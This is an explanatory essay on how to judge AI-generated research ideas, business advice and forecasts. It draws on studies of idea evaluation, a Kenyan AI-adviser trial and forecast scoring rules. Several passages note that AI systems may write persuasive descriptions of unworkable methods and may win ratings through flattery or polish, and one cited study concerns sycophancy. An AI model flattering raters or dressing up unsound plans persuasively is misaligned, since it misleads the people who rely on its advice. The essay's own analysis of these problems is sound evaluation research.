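*IdeaScientist* (2026), a paper on AI systems that generate research ideas, raises another difficulty. The result of carrying out an idea depends on the researcher's skill as well as on the idea. Ideas were assigned at random, so it is unlikely that the better researchers all received human ideas, and reviewers gave the two groups' code the same average score. But researchers spent longer on human ideas than on AI ideas, 113 hours compared with 94. And since only one researcher carried out each idea, a good idea could fail because of poor work, which would weaken the correlation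 between early and late scores.

The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the large fall in their ratings may not apply to newer models. A current model might propose more practical experiments, or it might write more persuasive descriptions of methods that don't work. The model's age matters less to the question of whether experts can predict results, because their ratings were also weakly correlated with results for the human ideas.

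Repeating the study with newer ideas would be the best way to find out, but the original took about 4,400 hours of researchers' time. In 2025, Si and colleagues considered coding agents too unreliable to do this work. The 2026 test TasteVal used a coding agent to run experiments that AI models had designed, so repeating the study may now take less of researchers' time.

### Predicting experimental results

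Researchers can also check expert judgments directly against experimental results, without a second panel of reviewers. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that had been compared in the same published paper. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked which method had done better on more of the paper's benchmarks. An expert's answer counted as wrong if it contradicted the results, even if other experts agreed with it.

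Wen and colleagues asked 25 researchers to predict which idea in each of 45 pairs about language models would work better. Five people who knew the area judged each pair, and the majority choice was correct for 22 of the 45 (48.9%). The best-performing researcher on each topic got only 60% right on average, and that figure overstates their accuracy because Wen and colleagues identified the best performers from the same answers.

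Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, only a little more than chance would produce. Each researcher's own vote helped to form the majority, so five people voting by coin toss would each match it about 69% of the time on average. This result is better evidence that the researchers were unsure than that they shared a mistaken theory.

The panel might have done better with more time, since it spent only nine minutes on each pair. With 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the true accuracy of a panel like this one could be 60%.

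The results were partly predictable. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs, showing it which method had won, and gave it summaries of related papers. It then predicted the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, compared with about 52% for the same model without the training. At least one method in each test pair dated from after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the comparison. Of the 45 pairs given to experts, the model got 29 right (64.4%) and the experts got 22, though the model's lead could be partly luck.

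Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts that might explain this success. Adding the names of famous laboratories to descriptions of the losing methods did not noticeably reduce accuracy. They also had an AI model suggest hundreds of superficial patterns, such as a preference for more mathematical methods, and checked whether accuracy stayed above a threshold when following a pattern would give the wrong answer. It did for 255 of the 289 patterns they tested. The system was somewhat biased towards complex and specialised methods, and they could not rule out other shortcuts.

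The system also predicted whether each new method had beaten the existing one it was compared with in unpublished projects from the study of 43 ideas. It was right for 21 of 33, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most of the new methods failed, always picking the existing method could also score above 50% without understanding any of the ideas.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extended this approach by training smaller models on results from public leaderboards, and found that they matched or beat leading general-purpose models. It did not establish how much the models would help a researcher choose ideas to pursue.

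Benchmark results are outcomes, but narrow ones. A method can score best on three benchmarks and still be too slow to use, and researchers can learn something important from a method that scores worse. Researchers also choose the benchmarks and competing methods for their own papers. Someone who can predict which method will win in a published paper may therefore be worse at predicting which research will be useful.

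### Reviewers' scores and citations as yardsticks

Many tests of AI judgment check advice against later opinions rather than outcomes. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise research plans with badly designed experiments. It used 1,099 papers submitted to a leading AI conference, with the results removed, and treated the reviewers' soundness scores as the answer key. Under ordinary instructions, 12 models approved an average of 74.0% of the plans from papers that reviewers had scored low. When told to reject any plan that was not clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of these, but the share of sound plans they recognised fell from 91.8% to 36.2%.

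The conference reviewers had seen the whole paper, including results that the models could not see. To make the comparison fairer, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans the researchers considered unsound.

The published percentages imply that expert judgments of the plans matched later expert judgments of the papers for 260 of the 327 plans, or about 80%, with a kappa of roughly 0.53. This is far more encouraging than the correlations for the 43 research ideas. One reason is that Ho and colleagues had excluded papers with middling scores and those on which reviewers disagreed. Another is that soundness depends largely on an experiment's design, which is already visible in the plan, while effectiveness depends on what the experiment finds. The agreement shows that experts can anticipate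 what other experts will say about a design, but it does not show whether the method will work.

In one test, Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the proposed experiments no longer tested the hypothesis. The share that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 approved fell from 77% to 1%. Because the researchers had added the flaw themselves, they knew which plans were defective without relying on a panel's opinions or waiting for results. The model missed subtler flaws more often, but a rater that reliably catches gross errors can save a funder money even if it can't rank the remaining plans.

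Each citation reflects another researcher's decision to mention a paper, which may depend on the paper's topic or its authors' reputation as well as its quality. So although citations look more objective than reviewers' scores because anyone can count them, a citation count is closer to a very large poll than to an experimental result. It can be the right measure for someone who wants to know which work will influence a field.

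*HindSight* (2026) scores AI-generated ideas by comparing them with research that people later published, using citations and publication venues as signs of impact. Ideas that a model judge had rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29), while those rated more feasible tended to score higher (0.25). *HindSight* interprets the first result as a sign that models fail to distinguish ideas that sound novel from ideas that anticipate the direction of research. The scoring method may explain part of that result, since an original idea is less likely to resemble what other people do next, and even an excellent idea would score badly if nobody pursued it.

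### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser and measured profit and revenue, which matter directly to the person taking the advice. The adviser used OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, usually with three to five suggestions. The 640 owners ran businesses such as poultry farms, clothes shops and internet cafés.

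A computer randomly assigned 322 of the owners to receive the adviser and 318 to receive a standard business guide. Owners who are more ambitious or live in busier towns are equally likely to end up in either group, so with enough people the groups should be similar except for the adviser. The average earnings of the owners who got the guide then show roughly what the others would have earned without the adviser.

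Otis and colleagues report that the two groups were similar at the start, with average ages of 25.7 and 26.0 and average monthly profits of 19,010 and 20,097 Kenyan shillings. After the adviser became available, average monthly profit in the group that had it rose by 37%, to 25,987 shillings. Profit in the other group also rose, by 28% to 25,699 shillings, so most of the increase would probably have happened without the adviser. Profits varied so much between businesses that chance could easily have produced the remaining difference.

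The main analysis combined profit and revenue into one measure and adjusted for each business's earlier performance. The adviser's estimated average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. On average, the adviser may have helped a little, had no effect or done slight harm.

The average effect combined different results for stronger and weaker businesses, a comparison Otis and colleagues had planned before the trial. The adviser reduced performance by about 8% among businesses that had been doing worse than the median, or nearly 10% in the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. It raised performance by about 15% among the stronger businesses, but the confidence interval for that gain includes zero. The difference between the two effects is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.013).

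Experts rating the advice would probably not have predicted that one group of owners would gain and the other lose, because both groups received similar suggestions. Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess from the AI's answers whether an owner's business had been strong or weak, and it was right 48.2% of the time, no better than chance.

The owners seem to have used the suggestions differently. Those with weaker businesses more often cut prices or bought advertising, which reduces profit unless it brings in enough customers. Those with stronger businesses more often chose changes suited to their own situation, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming equipment in an internet café. In an article from Columbia Business School, David Holtz, one of the researchers, concludes that people need some expertise of their own to use AI advice well.

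This explanation is less certain than the results. Researchers assigned the adviser at random, but owners chose what to ask and which suggestions to follow. In a February 2024 version of the paper, Otis and colleagues suggested that the results arose because owners of weaker businesses had asked about harder problems. In later versions, they found no clear difference in the questions and attributed the results to which suggestions owners followed. Researchers could test this later explanation by randomly assigning some owners a human coach to help them choose suggestions.

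The trial also has limits as evidence about AI advice today. It took place in 2023, and the researchers followed the businesses for only about two months after the adviser became available. An investment still costing money at that point might have paid off later. The owners reported their own profits, and those with an AI adviser might have wanted to report good news. The researchers gave the other owners a guide partly to make any such bias similar in both groups.

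### Testing ratings of policy advice

The Kenyan trial measured the effect of having an adviser, and a similar design could measure the value of expert ratings. Suppose a government runs 60 job centres and has two plans for each. Experts say which plan they prefer for each centre, and a coin toss decides whether the centre adopts that plan or the other one. If, a year later, 42% of jobseekers have found work under the preferred plans and 40% under the others, the best estimate is that following the experts adds two percentage points. With only 60 centres, the true figure could be quite different, and the government might need several years or many more centres to be confident.

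If every centre adopted the preferred plan, the government would learn whether employment rose, but not whether the experts had chosen well. With the coin toss, half the centres would adopt plans that experts consider worse, which is hard to justify when a plan looks dangerous. It is easier to justify when both plans are acceptable and nobody has shown that the experts can tell which will work better.

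A government can't test whether highly rated plans turn out better when the plan is a peace treaty or a decision to go to war. It could check how well the same advisers' ratings predict the results of smaller, more frequent decisions, such as whether aid projects finish on time. If the ratings predict those results poorly, the government has little reason to trust the advisers' ratings of a treaty. Even advisers who predict them well may be poor judges of a treaty, because they have seen hundreds of aid projects succeed or fail and very few treaties.

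## Forecasts scored by other people's forecasts

A forecast is easier to score than a treaty, because it states in advance what may happen and how likely that is. Once the result is known, evaluators usually compute a Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

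The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event has a true probability of q and the forecaster says p, the average score is

expected score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term depends only on how uncertain the event is, and the first is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% therefore expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70%, and 0.30 by reporting 100% to sound confident.

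One outcome reveals little about a forecaster's skill. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, writes in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Results for questions about the year 2100 will come too late to be useful, so researchers have looked for ways to score forecasts against other forecasts.

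### Distance from the consensus

If evaluators knew an event's true probability q, they could score a forecast p by its squared error, (p − q)², without waiting for the outcome. Proxy scoring uses a consensus forecast in place of q. When the consensus is 30%, a forecast of 40% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 80% scores 0.25.

The consensus can be the average forecast of a panel of experts or of everyone who answered. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a version that first extremizes the average, which means moving it away from 50%. Each forecaster usually has only part of the evidence and stays cautious, so the average is closer to 50% than the combined evidence would justify. The method assumes that the adjusted average is close to the true probability and not consistently too high or too low.

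A related method, from *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018), replaces the missing outcome with a guess and corrects for how often such guesses are wrong. Suppose the guess is right 80% of the time, whichever way the event turns out. A forecast of 90% would have a Brier score of 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it didn't. When the guess is that the event will happen, the corrected score is

(0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.81) / 0.6 = −0.26

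If the guess is that the event won't happen, swapping the two Brier scores in the same calculation gives 1.08. If the event happens, the forecaster gets the first score 80% of the time and the second 20%, which averages to 0.01, the correct Brier score. But evaluators have to estimate the 80% from the forecasts, and an error shared across forecasts would make that estimate too high.

Forecasters who don't know about proxy scoring have no reason to change their answers. Those who do know can get the best expected score by reporting what they think the consensus will be. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely but expects a consensus of 5% would do best to report 5%. Proxy scoring therefore rewards conformity, and rewards accuracy only to the extent that the consensus is accurate.

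### Forecasting a gold medal in mathematics

In 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts about threats to humanity and nearer-term developments in AI, climate technology and weapons. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved.

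One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the probability of that outcome at 2.3%, and domain experts had put it at 8.6%.

Suppose another forecaster had said 60% in 2022. The table shows how that forecast and three lower ones would have scored against each consensus at the time and against the eventual result. Lower scores are better in every column.

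| Forecast | Against superforecasters (2.3%) | Against domain experts (8.6%) | Brier score after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.006 | 0.98 |
| 2.3% | 0 | 0.004 | 0.95 |
| 8.6% | 0.004 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Scoring against either consensus would have given the forecaster who said 60% by far the worst score of the four, even though that forecast turned out to be by far the most accurate. Someone who thought a gold medal almost impossible would have scored nearly perfectly until 2025. Extremizing the consensus would have made this worse by moving it even closer to zero.

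One unlikely event doesn't prove that 2.3% was a bad forecast, but the superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the scores that language models later achieved on three other tests: 9.3% for MATH, 7.2% for MMLU and 20.1% for QuALITY. The domain experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Multiplying the superforecasters' four figures gives a probability of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, but this wrongly treats the results as independent, when faster progress in AI would raise scores on every test. The most likely explanation is that the superforecasters made one large mistake about the speed of progress, which affected all four forecasts.

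Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, far below the superforecasters' median of 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. A pessimist about these technologies would have scored badly against either group's forecasts, as would an optimist about AI. Choosing the better panel would also have been hard, because the experts were closer on AI and the superforecasters on climate technology.

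### Why the consensus is often hard to beat

The same tournament provides good evidence for trusting a consensus. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. Someone with no special knowledge who had to bet on all 38 questions would have done better to copy the median than a randomly chosen participant.

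Part of the reason is arithmetic. If one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. Their average forecast, 40%, scores 0.36. The Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the forecasters' average score. Averaging helps most when their errors differ, and doesn't help when they all make the same error.

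Prediction markets, where people bet on events, produce another kind of consensus. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared market prices with AI forecasts of 1,367 events, three-quarters of them in sport. The market's Brier score was 0.187, while the best of five representative models, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 0.184, a difference well within the margin of error. The other four scored between 0.189 and 0.219. Today's models are stronger, but in 2025 market prices were as accurate as almost any forecast available.

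The market did best shortly before an event, when traders reacted quickly to news, but several AI models beat it when the event was further away. The median forecasts in the 2022 tournament also did not outperform a simple program that assumed current trends would continue. Consensus scoring is most useful for distant events, but these results suggest that a consensus about them deserves less trust than one about events about to happen.

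A consensus forecast can be the best available and still be somewhat wrong. Using it as an answer key gives a perfect score to anyone who copies it and a worse one to anyone who improves on it. If the true probability is 30% and the consensus is 35%, this hardly matters, because a forecaster who says 80% will still score badly, as they should. Distance from the consensus can therefore identify wild guesses in fields where the consensus is usually close, but it can't identify the forecasters who know more than everyone else, because they too are far from the consensus.

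### Reciprocal scoring

Proxy scoring can be applied to forecasts that people have already made, whereas in reciprocal scoring organisers tell forecasters the rule beforehand to motivate them. In the method described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median forecast. If each forecaster expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict that team's median is to do the same.

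Forecasters might instead coordinate on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. Zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick search and 500 million takes serious modelling. If all three say zero, they win, and none can gain by changing their answer. The same is true of the other two numbers.

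Serious work becomes the only stable solution if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always works hard, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number. The last assumption is the most demanding because careful researchers often disagree about distant events. Even when they agree, it may be because they share an error.

Karger and colleagues also model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average:

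forecast = (α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of others) / (α + π)

Here α is how much she cares about being right and π is the size of the prize. If she thinks the others' errors will cancel out, she expects their average to match her own estimate, so she reports what she believes. But if she believes an AI system has a 60% chance of winning a gold medal, expects the other team to say 5%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth, she does best by reporting about 19%, or 5% if she cares only about the prize.

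Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another, and that large teams make private information less of a problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. A large team helps with facts that others would accept once they found them, but a forecaster who reads the same articles as everyone else and draws an unusual conclusion still has a reason to hide it.

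Reciprocal scoring worked well on questions that soon had answers. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to predict things such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices at the end of the month. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first could win $100 prizes for accuracy, the second could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third had a lottery in which accuracy did not matter. The table shows each group's median error relative to the lottery group's mean, in standard deviations, so lower figures are better.

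| Prize for | Error of best estimates | Error of full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People trying to match superforecasters gave best estimates about as accurate as those of people trying to predict the outcome. The matching group did slightly worse when the score covered the full range of values they considered possible (p = 0.03). Both groups clearly beat the lottery group. The superforecasters were more accurate than all of them, at −0.87 for best estimates, so their forecasts were a good target to match. The experiment shows that predicting a well-informed panel can motivate people just as well as predicting the facts, but it could not show what happens when the panel is badly wrong.

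Karger and colleagues then applied reciprocal scoring to policy. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Specifying immediate adoption avoids a common confusion between a policy's effects and the conditions that lead governments to adopt it. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths in a world with a mask mandate.

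The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to help most, preventing over 40,000 deaths in 2020. Nobody can check that figure, because the government did not adopt the combination. Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research on similar policies and found some support, such as for the low ranking of bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

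The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were too low. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and 110,212 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 had died by late September. Two skilled teams can therefore agree closely on policies while their forecasts of the epidemic are far off. The policy ranking may still have been right, since a forecaster can underestimate an epidemic and still know which measures slow it.

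In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of about 15%. Reciprocal scoring was therefore compatible with honesty for most participants, but it did give them an incentive to conform.

The method also depends on choosing people whose records predict how well they will do on the new question. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so a good record was little help in deciding whose estimate for 2100 to believe. On the Olympiad question, a superforecaster who said 2.3% would have been only about six percentage points below the domain experts' 8.6%, and so would have earned a nearly perfect reciprocal score.

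### The Bayesian truth serum

A scoring method can also reward some minority opinions. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed giving high scores to answers that are more common than people predicted. Each respondent chooses an answer and also estimates what percentage of the others will choose each option. The score has two parts:

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

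Here k is the respondent's answer, x̄ₖ is the share of people who chose it, and ȳₖ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share. A geometric average multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. The first part of the score is positive if the answer is more common than predicted. The second part compares the respondent's own prediction for each option j, yⱼ, with the actual share. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

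Suppose that in 2022, 100 experts had answered yes or no to whether an AI system would win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Thirty said yes, and each predicted that 25% of the group would say yes. Seventy said no, and each predicted that 10% would say yes. The geometric averages of all 100 predictions are 13.2% for yes and 85.2% for no.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | First part | Second part | Total |
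|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 13.2% | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| No | 70% | 85.2% | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.35 |

The experts who say yes score higher even though most of their colleagues disagree with them. Dissent alone doesn't earn a higher score. If only 10 experts had said yes and the average prediction had been 15%, the first part of their score would have been ln(0.10 / 0.15), or −0.41.

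The reward for honesty comes from how people estimate the popularity of their own views. Someone who thinks AI will win gold can count herself as one piece of evidence that people hold that view, so she should estimate its popularity higher than people who reject it do. She should then expect her true opinion to be more common than the group predicts, even if she knows she is in the minority. According to Prelec's 2019 slides, *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, the proof requires respondents to start from the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, update them correctly in light of their own opinion, and care only about their score. The proof also assumes an infinitely large group.

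Real respondents would struggle to check any of this themselves. *Game of Duels*, by Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, says that organisers usually don't explain the formula and tell people only that honest answers earn the best scores. Lehmann (2024) reviewed many such methods and suggested that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and use.

Even when most honest answers are wrong, the method can sometimes find the right one. In Prelec's example, a survey asked Americans whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Although 67% said yes, respondents had predicted that 77% would, so "no" was more popular than expected, and it was correct (the capital is Harrisburg). When the question was whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, 64% said yes and respondents had predicted 59%, so the majority answer was more popular than expected, and it was correct.

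People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also know that many others will say Philadelphia, while those who believe it is Philadelphia don't expect much disagreement. That difference reveals the better-informed group. In forecasting, though, nobody knows the answer yet, and a minority opinion may be more common than expected because a mistake has become fashionable. Under Prelec's assumptions, truth serum scores rank people by how much probability they gave to the truth, provided the full set of opinions contains enough information to establish it. Cvitanić and colleagues point out that even this ranking can fail in a finite group. The truth serum is better supported as a way to get honest opinions than to find out who is right about 2100.

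### Grading the reasoning behind a forecast

Evaluators can also assess a forecast before the event by reading its explanation. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), using 55,463 human forecasts about world politics and economics made between 2011 and 2015. An AI model, usually GPT-4o, checked each explanation for 60 patterns, such as using statistics from similar past events or oversimplifying a complex situation. A statistical procedure then combined the 60 results into one grade, giving weight to the patterns that had been associated with accurate forecasts.

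The correlation between grade and accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts. If grades and accuracy both followed a bell curve, the better-graded of two forecasts would be more accurate about 56% of the time. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged each forecaster's results over at least ten questions, the correlation was 0.51, which means the better-graded of two forecasters would be more accurate about 67% of the time under the same assumption. The grades were better at identifying poor forecasters than the best ones, and forecasters' accuracy in the previous year predicted their accuracy better than the grades did.

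On the forecasts that people had also rated, their ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the AI-based grades. The raters favoured longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. In a second, independent set of forecasts, however, people's ratings of how helpful an explanation was predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts about as well as the grades did.

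Researchers have also begun to use model judges to grade written forecasts by AI models. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), three researchers and a model judge used the same instructions to grade 60 written answers by AI models. The judge's scores differed from the researchers' by only 0.75 points out of ten on average, but the correlation between them was just 0.34. This can happen if most answers received similar scores, in which case the judge would seldom be far off but would not help much in telling better answers from worse ones. Like proxy scoring, this comparison measures closeness to other people's opinions.

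Karvetski and colleagues had firmer evidence because they knew how the events had turned out and could use the results to decide which patterns deserved weight. But their questions had stayed open for weeks or months, and the same weights might not suit forecasts about the end of the century, where a forecaster can cite excellent statistics about the past and still miss a change as large as the recent progress in AI.

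## Why fluent and conventional advice scores well

Advice can score well for several reasons besides its quality. In Karvetski and colleagues' study of human forecasts, raters favoured longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Suppose a council asks an AI system how to reduce homelessness. Raters may score its memo highly because it is clear and well organised (presentation), because it recommends something they already believe in (convention), or because it praises a plan they drew up themselves (flattery).

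An evaluator can separate the effects of presentation, flattery and convention by changing one thing at a time. Rewriting the memo without altering its recommendation would show the effect of presentation. Giving the same memo to people who had no part in the plan would show the effect of flattery. Convention is the hardest to measure because the evaluator would need a familiar recommendation and an unfamiliar one of equal merit, and nobody can be sure that two plans have equal merit before their results are known.

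### Clear writing as a sign of quality

Good presentation has some value in itself, since a manager can't act on a memo she can't follow. In human writing, it is also some evidence that the plan is good, because people who explain a plan clearly have usually thought it through. Language models write fluently about good and bad plans alike, so a rater can infer less about a plan from how well they present it.

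Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, studied how AI models respond to vague instructions from managers. They wrote 30 business scenarios, each with three ambiguities. In one, a company must decide how to launch an AI companion to which test users are becoming attached. The company's constitution forbids features that create dependency, an investor wants to maximise daily use, and nobody knows what a coming AI safety summit will decide. Management researchers resolved the ambiguities, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then gave advice on versions of each task with three ambiguities, one or none.

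A model judge scored the advice from 1 to 5. Resolving all the ambiguities raised the average score for respecting the task's constraints from 3.15 to 4.53. Scores for actionability (how specific and practical a plan is) did not change significantly. When Gemini had to advise on the AI companion without knowing what the summit would decide, it guessed the likely outcome and recommended safeguards to suit it. A rater who looked only at how actionable the plan was could easily have missed the guess.

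The actionability scores may have been right, since a plan can be specific and practical and still depend on a false assumption. They may also have had little room to vary, because sixteen managers who rated ten of the responses gave them an average of 4.61 out of 5. A manager who wants to know whether a plan will work needs to ask about its assumptions separately.

### When discounting surprising advice is rational

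Raters who mark down surprising advice may seem closed-minded, but a careful rater would often do the same. Before reading a plan, a rater has some idea of how well plans of that kind tend to work, which statisticians call a prior. Reading the plan provides new evidence, but the memo may leave things out and the rater may miss a flaw. A rational rater combines the two:

estimate = w × observed quality + (1 − w) × prior

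The weight w depends on how reliable the inspection is. If quality and inspection errors both follow bell curves, the best weight is

w = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of inspection error)

where variance measures how widely values spread around their average. If the quality of such plans has a variance of 4 and the inspection errors have a variance of 6, w is 0.4.

The table shows the scores out of ten that a rational rater would give two plans, first with that weight and then with a more reliable inspection.

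| Plan | Observed quality | Prior | Estimate with w = 0.4 | Estimate with w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Standard | 7 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

When w is 0.4, the rater prefers the standard plan, even though the unusual plan looked two points better on inspection. The rater switches to the unusual plan once w rises above 0.5.

The best defence of discounting surprising advice is that plans which look excellent on a quick reading are often worse than they seem. If unusual plans of some kind have an average quality of 4, those that look like a 9 will include a few excellent plans and many weaker ones with a flaw that the rater missed, so as a group they might average 6. A council that trusted its first impressions would often choose plans that turned out worse than it expected.

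The defence assumes the prior is accurate. A prior formed from past experience can be wrong when circumstances change. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a mathematics gold medal were probably relying on expectations from a time of slower progress.

The defence is also weaker for a panel's average than for a single rater. Suppose 100 people inspect the unusual plan, each using a w of 0.4, and their observations average 9. Each discounts what they saw, so their average rating is 6.0 and the standard plan still scores higher. But if their inspection errors are independent, the errors almost cancel out, and someone who could see all 100 observations should estimate the plan's quality at about 8.9. Adding more raters makes the average rating more precise but doesn't remove the discount. Extremizing an average forecast, which moves it away from 50%, is meant to correct a similar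 excess of caution.

### Grant reviewers and novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) measured how reviewers treated unusual proposals in a real competition for medical research funding. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 researchers at a US medical school to rate, from 1 to 10, the likely impact of 150 short proposals about hormone-related disease. Each reviewer received 15 proposals at random, without the applicants' names. To measure novelty, the team hired a librarian to label the proposals with standard medical keywords, then calculated the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

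Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower on a ten-point scale than the least novel ones, with a standard error of 0.64. The estimate comes from 689 reviews for which they could adjust for details such as the applicant's publication record and the proposal's length. Scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth.

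Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misjudge ideas outside their experience because they interpret those ideas using knowledge that no longer applies. But reviewers might also have learned that very unusual proposals tend to fail, in which case the low scores could be accurate. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no measure of how good the proposals were.

Boudreau and colleagues found no significant difference in how much specialists and more distant reviewers penalised novelty, which does not fit the simplest version of the rational rater. Specialists work on the proposal's topic, so they should be able to inspect it more reliably, rely less on their priors and penalise novelty less. They may have had more pessimistic priors, which would offset their better inspection, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

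Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal also scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random, so the evidence that this closeness lowers scores is stronger than the evidence that novelty does. They suggest that specialists score lower because they notice more flaws. A proposal can therefore lose points with reviewers who know its subject well, and lose more if it departs from what anyone in the field has done.

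A funder might still want some very novel proposals even if their average quality is lower. If it can test ten ideas cheaply and expand the one that works, an idea with a small chance of a breakthrough may be worth more than one that is reliably mediocre. An average score for expected impact doesn't show that chance. Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about familiar ones, so a funder could not have used disagreement to find the risky ideas with the most potential.

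### Novel ideas that contradict nothing

Raters don't always discount unusual ideas. In Si and colleagues' experiment, reviewers found AI research proposals more novel and exciting than human ones. This may be because they often assumed the methods would work, and so set aside the doubts that would otherwise have lowered their scores.

Another explanation is that an idea can look novel without contradicting its raters' beliefs. Combining rent vouchers with job training might be new to a city, but few housing experts would find it hard to accept. A proposal to abolish vouchers because they increase homelessness would contradict what many of them believe.

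AI models seem to produce many ideas that combine existing ones. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the titles and abstracts of related papers, asked for a new idea, and compared the answers with the ideas in 11,683 published papers. Between 47% and 64% of each model's ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate areas of research, compared with 12% of the human ideas. This might help explain why AI ideas look novel to reviewers, but Chen and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the ideas.

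The grant study also measured novelty by new combinations, but its most novel proposals scored badly, which complicates this explanation. The results may differ because the reviewers answered different questions. Medical reviewers scored likely impact on patients and research, so they had to consider whether an unfamiliar combination would work. Si and colleagues' reviewers could ignore that when they scored novelty and excitement.

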